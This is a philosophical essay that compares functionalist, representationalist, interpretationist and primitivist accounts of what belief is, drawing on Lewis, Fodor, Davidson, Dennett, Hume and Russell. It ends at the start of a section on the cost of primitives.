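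The three-sentence theory is much too short to be a good definition. Rain in front of someone's eyes tends to cause a certain pattern of activity in the retinas, and in a person who wants to stay dry, that pattern tends to lead to taking an umbrella. The pattern therefore fits our description of x, so by our definition anybody whose retinas are in that state believes that it is raining. Merely suspecting that it is raining may fit too, since a suspicion is enough to make many people take an umbrella. Lewis requires that one set of states fit the theory better than any other. If several fit equally well, the terms name nothing. On his version, our theory would not count retinal patterns as beliefs, but it would also imply that there is no such thing as the belief that it is raining.

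Adding more sentences to the definition would help distinguish belief from other states. The retinal pattern disappears when a person shuts his eyes, while the belief that it is raining doesn't. Someone who only suspects that it is raining won't usually state flatly that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal connections that philosophers have often seen as characteristic of belief. People tend to form beliefs by reasoning from other beliefs, and by attending to what is in front of them in good conditions. Their beliefs tend to combine with their desires to produce intentions, and to lead them to assert what they believe when conditions favour sincerity. These connections are only rough, and the encyclopedia notes that philosophers often endorse functionalism about belief without even briefly sketching such connections, though Brian Loar is a notable exception.

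Lewis would include in the definition every platitude about the causes and effects of mental states that is common knowledge among us. Some of these may be false, so it is enough that most are true and that the states in question come near enough to fitting them. Lewis says the notion of coming near enough is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". That is probably right, but people who think belief is primitive say much the same about belief.

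A longer theory might still apply to things that have no beliefs. Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, complains that functionalism is guilty of "liberalism", meaning that it attributes minds to things without them. Block later uses the example of pain. However complicated the theory of pain becomes, it seems conceivable that a state could have all the right causes and effects without being pain. This objection is more convincing for pain than for belief, because a state that doesn't hurt is hardly a pain, but Harry's belief about ties need not feel like anything while he is asleep.

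A more serious problem is that the Ramsey–Lewis method needs a theory of belief to convert into a definition, and most functionalists have not written theirs out. We therefore cannot check it against examples, as we can check Suits's conditions for playing a game against ring-a-ring-a-roses. Lewis also has not tested what he calls his working hypothesis, that words for mental states get their meaning from the platitudes. His one piece of evidence is that the platitudes seem close to being true by definition, which would explain why many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible. If he is wrong, having a certain causal role might still be what belief *is*, as having 79 protons is what makes something gold, but it would not define the ordinary concept.

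The method shows that Chisholm's circle is not a good reason for calling belief primitive. Even if a person needs the notion of desire to understand belief, and the notion of belief to understand desire, both may still be definable in other terms.

### Sentences in the head

Functionalists characterise a belief by what it does and can leave open what is inside the believer. Jerry Fodor, also a functionalist, is more specific. He holds that a person believes something if and only if they have a mental representation of it, a sentence in an inner "language of thought", and that representation plays a "belief-like" role. Philosophers sometimes say, metaphorically, that the sentence is in the person's "belief box".

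This can explain some things that a bare list of dispositions does not. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, which makes sense if thoughts have parts that people can rearrange. It also fits the way beliefs produce other beliefs. Stich's *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* gives the example of Maggie, who believes that all Italians love pasta. If she comes to believe that everyone at Sven's party is Italian, she will probably come to believe that everyone there loves pasta. This inference seems to depend on the logical form of what she believes.

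But the inner sentence cannot be what makes Maggie's state a belief, because she would presumably have the same inner sentence if she hoped that everyone at the party loved pasta. Only the "belief-like" role distinguishes believing from hoping, fearing and imagining, so a definition of belief has to explain what that role is.

Stich imagines that each of us has a tiny screen in the head that displays English sentences, and considers what would make those sentences our beliefs. If his screen showed only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, the sentences could hardly be what he believes. It would still not be enough for the screen to show exactly the right sentences, with "there is an elephant in front of me" appearing when an elephant comes into view and disappearing when it leaves. If a surgeon could remove the screen without changing anything Stich did or thought,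 the sentences would be only a by-product of his beliefs. To be beliefs, they must affect what he thinks and does. For example, a device might scan the screen, find "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and add "Sven loves pasta". The sentences would also have to play the right part in practical reasoning, but Stich says only that the details are "left to the imagination of the reader".

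That is fair enough in a thought experiment, since his purpose is to show that talk of sentences in the head makes sense. He also notes that most defenders of mental sentences are proposing a hypothesis about what beliefs are, which they expect science to confirm, rather than analysing the ordinary concept. But a definition based on this account has to describe the role, either by mentioning believing, which is circular, or by giving typical causes and effects, which takes us back to functionalism.

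In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) doubts that the role can be specified. We could have a huge variety of nearly redundant representations of any one state of affairs. Suppose Joe goes to the fridge. He might be using the stored sentence "There is beer in the fridge", "The fridge contains beer" or "There are four bottles on the bottom shelf". Anyone who claims that a stored sentence causes the action should be able to say which one, but it isn't clear what would make one answer right. It is also hard to say which of these sentences Joe has stored.

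Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe psychological generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs, and argue that mental representations explain these findings better than dispositions do. If they are right, scientists could fill in the belief-like role bit by bit, without waiting for a philosophical definition. But these discoveries about the state would not define the concept of belief.

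Fred Dretske tried to explain representation in more basic terms. On his account, an organism represents that something is the case if it contains a system whose function is to be in a certain state only when that is the case. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this leads them down, away from surface water, which has too much oxygen for them. The magnets therefore represent the direction of safer water, but Dretske doesn't think the bacteria have beliefs. He thinks belief requires many such systems working together to guide the organism's behaviour, partly as a result of learning. He regards exactly how rich this arrangement must be as a question of terminology. That may be sensible, but it means he doesn't give conditions that settle which organisms have beliefs.

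### Is believing representing at all?

Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, a chapter of the 2026 collection *The Nature of Belief*, thinks that all this starts from a mistake. The word "belief" can mean what a person believes or the person's believing of it, and we easily confuse the two. What a person believes can be true or false, but Hunter denies that the believing can be.

Hunter argues that believing, like being tall, is a quality that things have and not a kind of thing. We can count tall chairs or tall people, but not "talls". If Jones believes that the 504 streetcar stops at Garden Avenue, it is odd to ask how many believings of this she has, or whether she might have two, as she has two lungs. Similarly, if Ingrid owns twenty books, she has twenty possessions, but there is no sensible answer to how many "ownings" she has. Hunter concludes that since believing is not an entity,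 it is not the sort of thing that could represent the world, and that it is the believer who is right or wrong.

The point about counting seems correct, but Fodor could accept it. Owning a house may consist largely in having one's name entered in a public register, and we can count the entries even though we can't count the ownings. Similarly, believing could be a state of a person and still consist in having a certain representation in the head. Hunter's argument shows that believing is not itself a representation, but it leaves open whether believers need representations.

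Hunter also denies that believing is a disposition. When Tamar travels from Toronto to London, she gains an opportunity to walk along Regent Street, but no new capacity to walk. Hunter thinks that coming to believe something is similarly a change of position, which gives a person new reasons for using capacities she already has. Gilbert Ryle wrote that someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin is prone to skate warily. Hunter replies that her belief is revealed by the fact that she skates warily *because*, as she sees it, the ice is thin, and not by the wary skating itself.

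This correction is useful, since a nervous beginner skates warily on thick ice. On Hunter's own account, to believe something is to be in a position to do, think and feel things in light of a possibility that would make the believer right if it obtained. But somebody who merely suspects that the ice is thin also seems to fit this description. She skates warily in light of the possibility that it is thin, and if it is thin, her suspicion is right. Hunter could answer that she is acting in light of something else, that the ice *might* be thin, and that she believes this. But to apply the account, we would then have to know which possibility a person is acting in light of, and it is hard to see how to tell without already knowing what she believes.

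Hunter doesn't claim to reduce belief to something else. His account is about rational beings, and he says that only believers are rational and only rational beings have beliefs. He doesn't try to define "rational" beyond saying that a rational being can act in light of how things are or might have been. This makes the account circular. Like Schwitzgebel's stereotypes, it may help us understand belief better, but it couldn't introduce the notion to someone who lacked it.

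### Resistance to changing one's mind

After rejecting assent and betting as definitions of belief, McGinn finds it tempting to conclude that belief is primitive, but then tries another definition. It is harder to convince someone that a proposition is false if he already believes it than if he has no opinion. For example, it takes more to turn a theist into an atheist than to turn an agnostic into one. McGinn therefore defines belief as reluctance to accept the opposite. This definition covers idle and theoretical beliefs as well as practical ones. It also accounts for how making up one's mind affects later changes of opinion, which the other accounts mostly leave out.

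McGinn calls this a definition only in a weaker sense, one that doesn't explain belief in other terms. McGinn is right, because accepting that sharks don't bite means coming to believe that they don't. "Reluctance to accept the opposite" therefore means reluctance to believe the opposite.

We could try to remove the circle using Lewis's method. Suppose there is an attitude x such that having x towards a proposition makes it harder to acquire x towards its opposite. This doesn't mention belief, but it fits hope as well as it fits belief. A farmer who hopes for rain on Saturday is harder to bring round to hoping for a dry Saturday than a neighbour who doesn't care either way. McGinn notices a similar pattern in desire, since wanting something involves being unwilling to do without it. We would have to say what kind of reluctance is special to belief, perhaps by bringing in evidence, as some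 philosophers would argue.

Reluctance to accept the opposite is not sufficient for belief, even if we let McGinn use the word "accept". A mother may have no idea whether her son stole the money, yet be unable to bear the thought that he did. She will resist accepting that he is guilty far more strongly than if she didn't care, but it doesn't follow that she believes he is innocent.

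## The view that beliefs are what skilled interpreters find

Almost anyone can see, without a definition of belief, that a mother who can't bear to think her son is a thief may still not believe he is innocent. People often make such judgements about relatives, strangers and characters in novels, and they usually agree. Interpretationists start from this skill and hold that beliefs are what we find when we interpret one another well. Of the four views of belief, this is the closest to the comparison with games, because people learn to interpret one another by training and example, however exactly children do it.

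What is inside a believer also matters less on this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. On Fodor's view, Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points only if he has a suitable representation in his head. For an interpretationist, what he does and would do is enough.

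### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker without knowing in advance what the speaker's words mean or what he believes. He called this *radical interpretation*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* notes that the theory covers people we meet in a supermarket queue as well as speakers of unknown languages, but it is easiest to follow when the language is unknown. Suppose Ruth lands on a remote island and meets a fisherman called Oru, whose language nobody has studied.

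Ruth begins by noting which sentences Oru holds true, and when. Davidson assumes that she can detect this before she knows what the sentences mean. She can't begin with a list of Oru's beliefs, because the evidence has to be "sufficiently distant" from the notions it is meant to explain, as Gross puts it in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*. After some weeks she finds that Oru holds "ruk sela" true when a boat is coming towards him, and "tam sela" true when a goat is.

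This doesn't yet tell her what the sentences mean, because whether Oru holds a sentence true depends on both what he means by it and what he believes. Perhaps "ruk sela" means that a boat is coming, and Oru believes that one is. Or perhaps it means that a whale is coming, and Oru believes that all boats are whales. Either way, he would hold the sentence true at the same times. Chisholm had the same trouble with Karl, who called a fox "Hund".

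Davidson's solution is to hold one unknown fixed while solving for the other, an idea he took from Ramsey's work on decisions. Ruth assumes that Oru mostly believes what she believes about the things in front of them both. So when a boat is coming in plain view, she takes Oru to believe that a boat is coming, and concludes that "ruk sela" probably means that. She drops the whale translation because it would make him wrong about every boat he sees.

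She also assumes that Oru's beliefs are coherent. He holds "vo ruk sela" true only when he doesn't hold "ruk sela" true. If he isn't contradicting himself, "vo" probably means "not".

One foggy evening, Oru points out to sea, says "ruk sela" and goes down to the jetty to catch the rope. Ruth, standing further out on the rocks, sees that the thing in the water is a tree. She could make what he said true by revising her translation so that "ruk" applies both to boats and to trees in fog. But Oru never calls a floating tree "ruk" on a clear day, and his going to catch a rope makes sense only if he expects a boat. She makes better sense of him by keeping the translation and concluding that he wrongly believes a boat is coming. Davidson writes that "error is what gives belief its point", because he thinks we need the notion of belief to account for the difference between the sentences people hold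 true and the ones that are true.

Once Ruth knows enough words, she can interpret sentences with no obvious cause nearby, such as ones about Oru's dead ancestors. She and Oru may disagree a great deal about these, but Davidson thinks people can disagree only against a background of massive agreement. If Oru were wrong about nearly everything, including boats, goats and the weather, Ruth would have no reason to think any of his beliefs were about boats. She ends up with a single theory that assigns meanings to Oru's sentences and beliefs to Oru, and she judges it by how much sense it makes of everything he says and does.

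This account of how to interpret people could be right without telling us what belief is. Doctors diagnose measles from rashes and blood tests, but measles is an infection, not a rash. Ellis's *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* finds little in Davidson's writings to explain why interpretation should tell us what belief is. Davidson once wrote that all understanding of another person's speech involves radical interpretation, but he later gave this up. Ellis concludes that Davidson assumes from the start that interpretation can reveal the nature of the mind. Ellis does not say the assumption is false, but without it the story of Ruth and Oru is compatible with beliefs being hidden inner states that interpreters detect more or less well.

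### The chess machine

Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism doesn't require believers to have a language. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its moves, and describes three strategies, which he calls *stances*.

In the *physical stance*, we predict what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. We could in principle trace the currents through the computer until it printed its move, but this would take far too much work. People normally use the physical stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that a computer full of flood water won't play.

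In the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will work as its designers intended. A player who knew the program could work out its next move by following its instructions. Likewise, anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring from how it is set, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. But Dennett notes that the best chess programs of the day had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

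The player's best hope is to ask which move would be most rational, given the rules, the position and the aim of winning. This is the *intentional stance*, in which we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. We do the same with a mouse that can see a cat by one hole and cheese by the other.

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that this strategy works, and set aside the question of whether the computer *really* has beliefs. But in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, to believe a proposition is to be a system for which that proposition "occurs as a belief in the best (most predictive) interpretation".

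On this view, being able to interpret something as having beliefs is not enough to make it a believer. Dennett considers a lectern, which we could interpret as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, so the interpretation gives us no new power to predict what it does. A thermostat is a less clear case. Dennett is willing to say that it believes the room is too cold, but this is a very thin sort of belief, since the same device with different attachments could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

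Robert Nozick raised another worry, that believers might exist only in the eye of the beholder. Suppose Martians could predict everything we do from physics alone, and needed the intentional stance towards us no more than an engineer needs it towards a thermostat. In Dennett's reply, the Martians correctly predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors by telephone. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded in the same way. Dennett argues that Martians who didn't notice this would have overlooked a real pattern. On his view, we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

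*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains what makes a pattern real. Dennett describes a picture of ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, except that a few dots are the wrong colour. We could describe it by listing the colours of all 900 dots, but it is shorter to state the rule and list the exceptions. He says a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of it. If the colours were random, there would be no such description.

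He then returns to chess, this time in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on is on, and every other cell is off. This rule is the whole physics of the Life world, but in principle someone could arrange the cells into a working computer that plays chess against itself. By one estimate, such a computer would take up about ten trillion cells if it could also copy itself. On a screen with cells a millimetre wide, it would be about three kilometres across and look like a hazy glow.

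Someone who knew only the rule of Conway's Game of Life could predict the next move of a chess computer built in it by calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who guessed that the computer was playing chess could instead work out White's best move. Her prediction could be wrong if the program played badly or stray cells broke the machine, but it would take far less calculation. Dennett thinks people's beliefs are real in the same way. If you throw a brick at a man, you can predict that he will duck without tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from there to his muscles. On Dennett's view, the man need not have sentences in his head that match your description, any more than a bird's wing has to contain the principles of aerodynamics.

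This is a good answer to the worry about the beholder. But it doesn't tell us which real patterns are beliefs, since taking the design stance towards an alarm clock also saves work, and so does the rule about black and white dots. Beliefs are the patterns we pick out by interpreting things *as believers*, so Dennett is still using the notion of belief.

### What the view leaves undefined

Interpretationists can state their view as a condition:

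*S believes p if and only if S is correctly interpretable as believing p.*

If interpretationism is right, a person believes something if and only if a skilled interpreter would interpret them as believing it. But this condition isn't informative, because it contains the word "believing". Someone who knows nothing about games would be no better off if we told them that an activity is a game if and only if a competent speaker would correctly call it one.

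The fuller versions of the view are circular too. Dennett says openly that we have to ascribe beliefs and desires together, and that the circle is "no accident". Davidson's interpreter starts from which sentences a speaker holds true, and holding a sentence true seems to be just believing that it is true. Still, Ruth can tell that Oru holds "ruk sela" true before she has any idea what he believes about the harbour. Davidson's method therefore explains how she gets from the sentences Oru holds true to his particular beliefs, but not what holding a sentence true is. Davidson would not have minded this, since he thought it folly to try to define truth and did not try to define meaning either.

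If we could say what makes an interpretation correct without using the notion of belief, we would have an informative definition of belief after all. Dennett comes close to doing so, because he tests an interpretation by whether its predictions come true, and we can state many predictions without mentioning anyone's mind. If we overhear Mrs Gardner on the phone asking her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with the boss, we can predict that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one holding a bottle.

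We would also need to write down the rules for interpreting people. Dennett offers a few, such as attributing to people the truths that are relevant to their interests and that their experience has made available to them. With a full set of rules, we could replace "belief" and "desire" with variables, as Lewis does, and interpretationism would become a kind of functionalism. But Dennett's basic rule is to attribute the beliefs a thing *ought* to have, and many of Davidson's followers deny that any set of rules can capture what people ought to believe.

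The condition can also be read weakly. Ellis distinguishes the plain "if and only if" claim from *constitutive* interpretationism, on which believing something consists in being interpretable as believing it. A liquid is an acid if and only if a good enough chemist would correctly classify it as one, but the chemist's verdict doesn't make it an acid. By contrast, there may be nothing more to a hat's being in fashion than stylish people being willing to wear it. Even Fodor could accept the plain claim if he thought that an ideal interpreter would never make a mistake about the sentences in people's heads, so only the constitutive claim competes with his view.

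Someone who accepts the constitutive claim can hold that the concept of belief is primitive, meaning that it has no informative definition, without holding that believing is a basic feature of the world, as charge is. Whether Oru can be interpreted as believing that a boat is coming presumably depends entirely on his behaviour, his dispositions and his surroundings.

### How people actually attribute beliefs

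Ruth and the chess player are idealised interpreters, since Ruth has endless patience and the chess player cares only about the next move. Other philosophers have tried to stay closer to how people ordinarily ascribe beliefs. In *Mind Ascribed* (2010), Bruno Mölder defends what he calls the ascription theory, which holds that to have a mental state with a particular content is for that state to be "canonically ascribable" to you. Roughly, this means that our established ways of ascribing mental states would support ascribing it. The condition has the same structure as the interpretationist's, but it replaces the ideal interpreter with our ordinary standards.

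In *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, Curry (2018) argues that belief depends on actual attributors. A believer shows a pattern in what they tend to do, think and feel, and this pattern counts as a belief because somebody who actually attributes beliefs identifies it with "taking the world to be some way". Curry compares beliefs to colours. A tomato's surface would reflect some wavelengths of light more than others even if nobody had eyes, but Curry thinks that the red we see involves both this property and the people who see it. Similarly, a person's dispositions exist whether or not anyone notices them, but they count as a belief only in relation to somebody who attributes beliefs.

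Curry also argues that people who attribute beliefs follow many different norms. Davidson's interpreter tries to make people intelligible and Dennett's tries to predict what they will do, but ordinary attributors have these aims and others. Suppose a man smokes twenty cigarettes a day and says that smoking will kill him. His wife, wondering whether to hide his cigarettes, may say he doesn't really believe it, while a judge deciding whether a tobacco company misled him may say he does. If both are using the notion properly, there may be no single answer to what the man believes, and Curry accepts a form of relativism for this reason. One could instead say that the wife and the judge want to know different things, only one of which is whether he believes it. But it is hard to say which one without a definition or some other reason to favour one of their standards.

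*Lack of Attitude* (2026) compares beliefs with character traits. We explain what people do by calling them generous or cowardly, even though these words may not correspond to any stable trait. The chapter proposes that when we say what people believe, we are likewise giving a useful model of their unconscious dispositions, not reporting a robust, enduring state. For example, "Joe believes there is beer in the fridge" might be a simple model of many of Joe's tendencies that leaves out that he is too stingy to tell his guests about the beer. The chapter holds that such ascriptions are idealised but that we can't understand human behaviour without them.

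Some interpretationists have put this more starkly. Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* quotes Dennett's 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, but that talk of them is "practically indispensable". Even if belief ascriptions are models, some can be better than others. Treating the moon as a single point works well for calculating its orbit but badly for landing on it. If ascriptions are models, we should ask how well "Joe believes there is beer in the fridge" fits Joe for a given purpose, and no list of necessary and sufficient conditions would answer that.

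The closer we tie belief to our practices, the more beliefs may seem like chess pieces, which exist only because people follow certain rules. Almost anything can be a rook if the players treat it as one, including a lump of wood, a person standing on a square or a pattern of electrical impulses. Lance (1998), in *Some Reflections on the Sport of Language*, points out that sports equipment is different. The rules also determine what counts as a football, but a football must be made of certain materials and be about the right size and weight. Lance thinks mental states are like footballs because they have a place in our practice of giving and asking for reasons but must also be physical states with the right effects.

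Lance imagines two people who assert that junk food is bad for you. One believes it, and the other is playing devil's advocate. In the debate, both must meet our challenges with the same arguments, but only the believer's state inclines her to avoid junk food. This is a convincing reason not to define belief by its role in debate alone. Dennett can agree, since he would predict that the two will order different lunches. The example doesn't give us a definition of belief, because someone would still have to specify the right effects, which functionalists have mostly not done.

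### Believers without interpreters

Oru presumably had beliefs about boats before Ruth arrived, and would have had them if he had lived alone. Most interpretationists can accept this even though they explain belief by interpretation, because they require only that a believer be interpretable. In Dennett's terms, the intentional stance would have worked on Oru even if nobody had tried it.

A harder case is someone who never gives any evidence of a belief. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, holds that a person is interpretable as having a thought if there is enough evidence of it in what actually happens, or if there would be enough in at least one suitable situation that doesn't arise. Cameron developed this account for thoughts in dreams and then applied it to deceivers and paralysed people. It also fits the Muscovite who privately condemned Stalin's purges in 1937,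 since he might have said so in safer times.

The word "suitable" needs explaining, however. Even if our Muscovite had privately approved of the purges, he might have come to condemn them if he had lost a brother to them, and we can't count that as evidence of what he believed in 1937. The obvious way to exclude such situations is to require that he has not changed his mind, but that requirement uses the notion of belief. This matters little to someone who isn't offering a definition of belief.

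The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by searching a huge store of conversations prepared in advance. Cameron accepts that this machine is a thinker by Cameron's test, and argues that we should not trust our intuition that it isn't one.

Davidson holds the more demanding view that only creatures in communication with others can have thoughts. The interpretationist's condition doesn't imply this, and Davidson's view would exclude a dog that seems to believe its dinner is in the bowl. Curry's requirement that somebody actually attribute beliefs might also seem to exclude Oru on his own, unless it is enough that somebody, somewhere, attributes beliefs to people whose lives follow that sort of pattern.

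A related worry is that this view leads to a regress of interpreters. If one person's beliefs depend on an interpreter's beliefs and interests, the interpreter's must depend on somebody else's. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* argues that the correct interpretation should not depend on any particular interpreter's interests or abilities. If a lion could talk, we would have to interpret it in light of what matters to lions. If we met creatures much like us but with the eyesight of bees, we should say that they have beliefs about ultraviolet colours, though we can't see those colours. This is a good reply, but it leaves the interpreter a much smaller role, because "what an interpreter would find" becomes shorthand for whatever makes the best sense of the believer.

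### Rival interpretations

Two interpretations can make equally good sense of a person. Davidson thought this was harmless. The air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, and two interpreters can similarly use different sentences to capture the same facts about someone's beliefs.

Dennett thinks the differences between interpreters can be more serious. He imagines Brown and Jones, who have slightly different views of the beliefs and desires of Ella, a woman they both know. They usually make the same predictions about her, and when they differ, each is right about as often as the other. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones disagrees. If she does, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he expects to make, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what she would order in a restaurant. Dennett says there may be no deeper fact that makes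 either account the true one.

Many people will feel there must have been a fact about what Ella believed, whatever Brown and Jones could tell. Dennett gives them some reassurance. Interpreters can be wrong. If someone can maintain that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded only by supposing she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, they should give up that interpretation. Equally good rival interpretations should also be very rare with human beings. A thermostat's states could be about a room or a water tank, but the more ways a thing has of finding out about the world and acting in it, the harder it is to find two quite different interpretations that both fit.

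Ella is not the best example for Dennett's purpose. He admits that the evidence would come to favour Brown in her last moments, but says that nobody could have predicted this earlier without leaving the intentional stance for the physical or design stance. That may be true of some decisions. But if Ella had confided in a friend that morning, an ordinary interpreter could have used what she said, and Jones would have had little excuse for ignoring it. Dennett's claim is more plausible where a person's words and actions support both interpretations, as they seem to with the smoker.

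## The view that believing is an irreducible relation

Dennett thinks that when Brown and Jones interpret Ella equally well, there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right. Anyone who insists that there must be such a fact can hold that believing is a basic fact about minds. On this view, Ella's belief is a relation between her and a proposition, and it does not consist in her brain states, her dispositions or what an interpreter would say. These may cause the belief or be evidence of it, as the needle of a meter is evidence of an electric charge.

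Few philosophers have defended exactly this claim. Many more have said that belief cannot be defined, and they have given different reasons.

### A feeling nobody could describe

David Hume asked how believing something differs from merely having it in mind, as a reader has the events of a novel in mind. Hacker's *Of the Ontology of Belief* sets out Hume's reasoning. The difference can't lie in what the person is thinking, since one person can believe exactly what another only imagines. It also can't be something we add to the thought when we choose, because then we could believe whatever we liked. Hume concluded that the difference is a feeling, produced by causes we don't control. He tried calling this feeling force, vivacity, solidity, firmness and steadiness, and admitted that none of these words was exact. In the end he said that its "true and proper name is belief", a word that everybody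 understands.

The psychologist William James wrote much the same in 1890, that belief "feels like itself" and that we can say little more. In 1921 Bertrand Russell also took beliefs to be feelings or sensations attached to a content. He said he could not analyse these sensations, but he would not say that nobody could. He was right to be careful, because a feeling that someone can't analyse may still have parts, just as a diner who can't describe the taste of a sauce may still be tasting vinegar, salt and mustard.

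Hacker has several objections to the idea that belief is a feeling, besides the familiar one that people go on believing things they aren't thinking about. Muddy paw prints on the lawn are a reason to believe that a fox has been there. But a mere sensation has causes, not reasons, so it would be unclear why the paw prints should support it. Feeling sure or doubtful is more than a sensation, but then we have to explain the feeling in terms of belief. Hacker also asks how anyone could learn the word if it named a feeling, since nobody can point out a private feeling to a child. Children learn to put "I believe" in front of a statement when their grounds for it fall short of certainty.

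These are good reasons to deny that belief is an indescribable feeling, but they don't show that belief is definable. Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, held in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785) that believing is a simple operation of the mind. He thought it has no logical definition and needs none, because everyone understands the word. Nothing in Hacker's list refutes this. Hacker denies that believing is a feeling, a mental state or a disposition, but he doesn't call it simple. Like Strawson, he thinks we understand belief better by tracing its links with other notions.

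### Being about something

In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano gave a different reason for thinking that minds contain something basic. Bealer recounts in *Materialism and the Logical Structure of Intentionality* that Brentano claimed every mental phenomenon is directed at an object and no physical phenomenon is. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love, we love something. A stone can hit a window, but it isn't *about* the window. Brentano first said that the object exists in the mind in a special way, but later gave this up. Philosophers now usually express his idea by saying that mental phenomena, and only they, are about something, and they call this aboutness *intentionality*.

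Hopes and fears are about things too, so aboutness can't be what makes a state a belief. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, describes a popular picture on which one property of an inner state makes it a belief and another makes it the belief that it is raining. A philosopher could think either property is basic without thinking both are. For example, she could hold that nothing explains why a state is about rain, but that such a state is a belief if it makes people who want to stay dry carry umbrellas. Brentano's argument concerns aboutness, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that believing is basic.

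Chisholm brought Brentano's idea into English-language philosophy and looked for marks of it in sentences. If James knocks over a lamp, there must be a lamp. But James can believe that there are tigers in India, or fail to believe it, whether or not there are any. Bealer thinks such criteria were promising but deficient. One difficulty is that "It is probable that this atom will decay within an hour" behaves in the same way, since the atom may or may not decay whether the sentence is true or false, and the sentence isn't about anybody's mind. Chisholm later stopped looking for purely logical marks. He defined some basic logical notions in terms of a person conceiving something and used these to define intentionality, which comes close to accepting the circularity he had found in attempts to define belief.

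Bealer argues that a lot depends on whether anyone can give a general account of what intentional phenomena have in common. If no such account exists, he argues, they share a property, their aboutness, that isn't physical, and so they are not purely physical themselves. This follows if "no account" means that aboutness does not consist in anything else, but not if it means only that we can't define the notion. A Roman goldsmith couldn't have defined gold in terms of atoms, even though gold is made of them. Bealer then offers his own analysis.

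### Russell's relation without propositions

If believing is a relation, it must relate the believer to something, usually taken to be a proposition. Russell saw a problem with this when the proposition is false. Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, but she doesn't. If his belief relates him to a single thing, Desdemona's love for Cassio, then it relates him to something that doesn't exist. Russell had once accepted false propositions as real objects, but later found this hard to believe.

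From 1910 he argued instead that believing relates a person to several things at once. Writing B for believing, we can represent Othello's belief as

B(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio).

On the *multiple relation theory*, Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio relates him to Desdemona, loving and Cassio. All of these are real in the play, including loving, since Othello loves Desdemona. The belief would be true if Desdemona, loving and Cassio combined into a fact, Desdemona's loving Cassio, but they don't, so it is false. The theory removes propositions from the account of belief but leaves the believing relation, B, undefined. If Othello had only feared that Desdemona loved Cassio, we would need another relation between the same four things, and the theory includes no account of how the two relations differ.

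The best-known difficulty for Russell's theory is explaining the order of a belief's ingredients. Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio has the same ingredients as the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona. Russell said at first that believing itself puts them in order. In 1913 his student Wittgenstein objected that an account of judgement must show why it is impossible to judge nonsense. Nobody can believe that Desdemona handkerchiefs Cassio, yet nothing in the theory stops believing from relating Othello to Desdemona, a handkerchief and Cassio. Russell abandoned the theory within a few years.

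Crawford (2014), in *Propositional or Non-Propositional Attitudes?*, examines a modern version by Michael Jubien. On this version, believing that all dogs bark relates the believer to the property of being a dog, the property of barking, and the relation that holds when everything with one property has the other. The difficulty about order comes back when we reason about beliefs:

1. Hillary believes that all dogs bark.
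2. Bill believes everything Hillary believes.
3. So Bill believes that all dogs bark.

If Hillary believes that all dogs bark, and Bill believes everything Hillary believes, it obviously follows that Bill believes that all dogs bark. This is easy to explain if beliefs are relations to propositions. Where h is Hillary, w is Bill and p is the proposition that all dogs bark, the argument has the valid form B(h, p); for every x, if B(h, x) then B(w, x); so B(w, p). Without propositions, the second premise has to say that Bill's believing relates him to everything that Hillary's believing relates her to. But Bill could be related to the same things by believing that everything that barks is a dog. The premises would then be true and the conclusion false.

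We could add that Bill must be related to these things *in the same way* as Hillary, but then the argument has to refer to ways of being related. Crawford suggests that Hillary and Bill share a type of mental act, that of predicating one thing of another, and concedes that defenders of propositions may say that such act types simply are propositions. If they are right, the repaired theory brings back the propositions Russell wanted to remove. Moreover, someone who supposes for the sake of argument that all dogs bark presumably performs the same sort of act without believing it. So we still don't know what makes the relation believing, whether its object is a proposition or an act type.

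### What primitives cost

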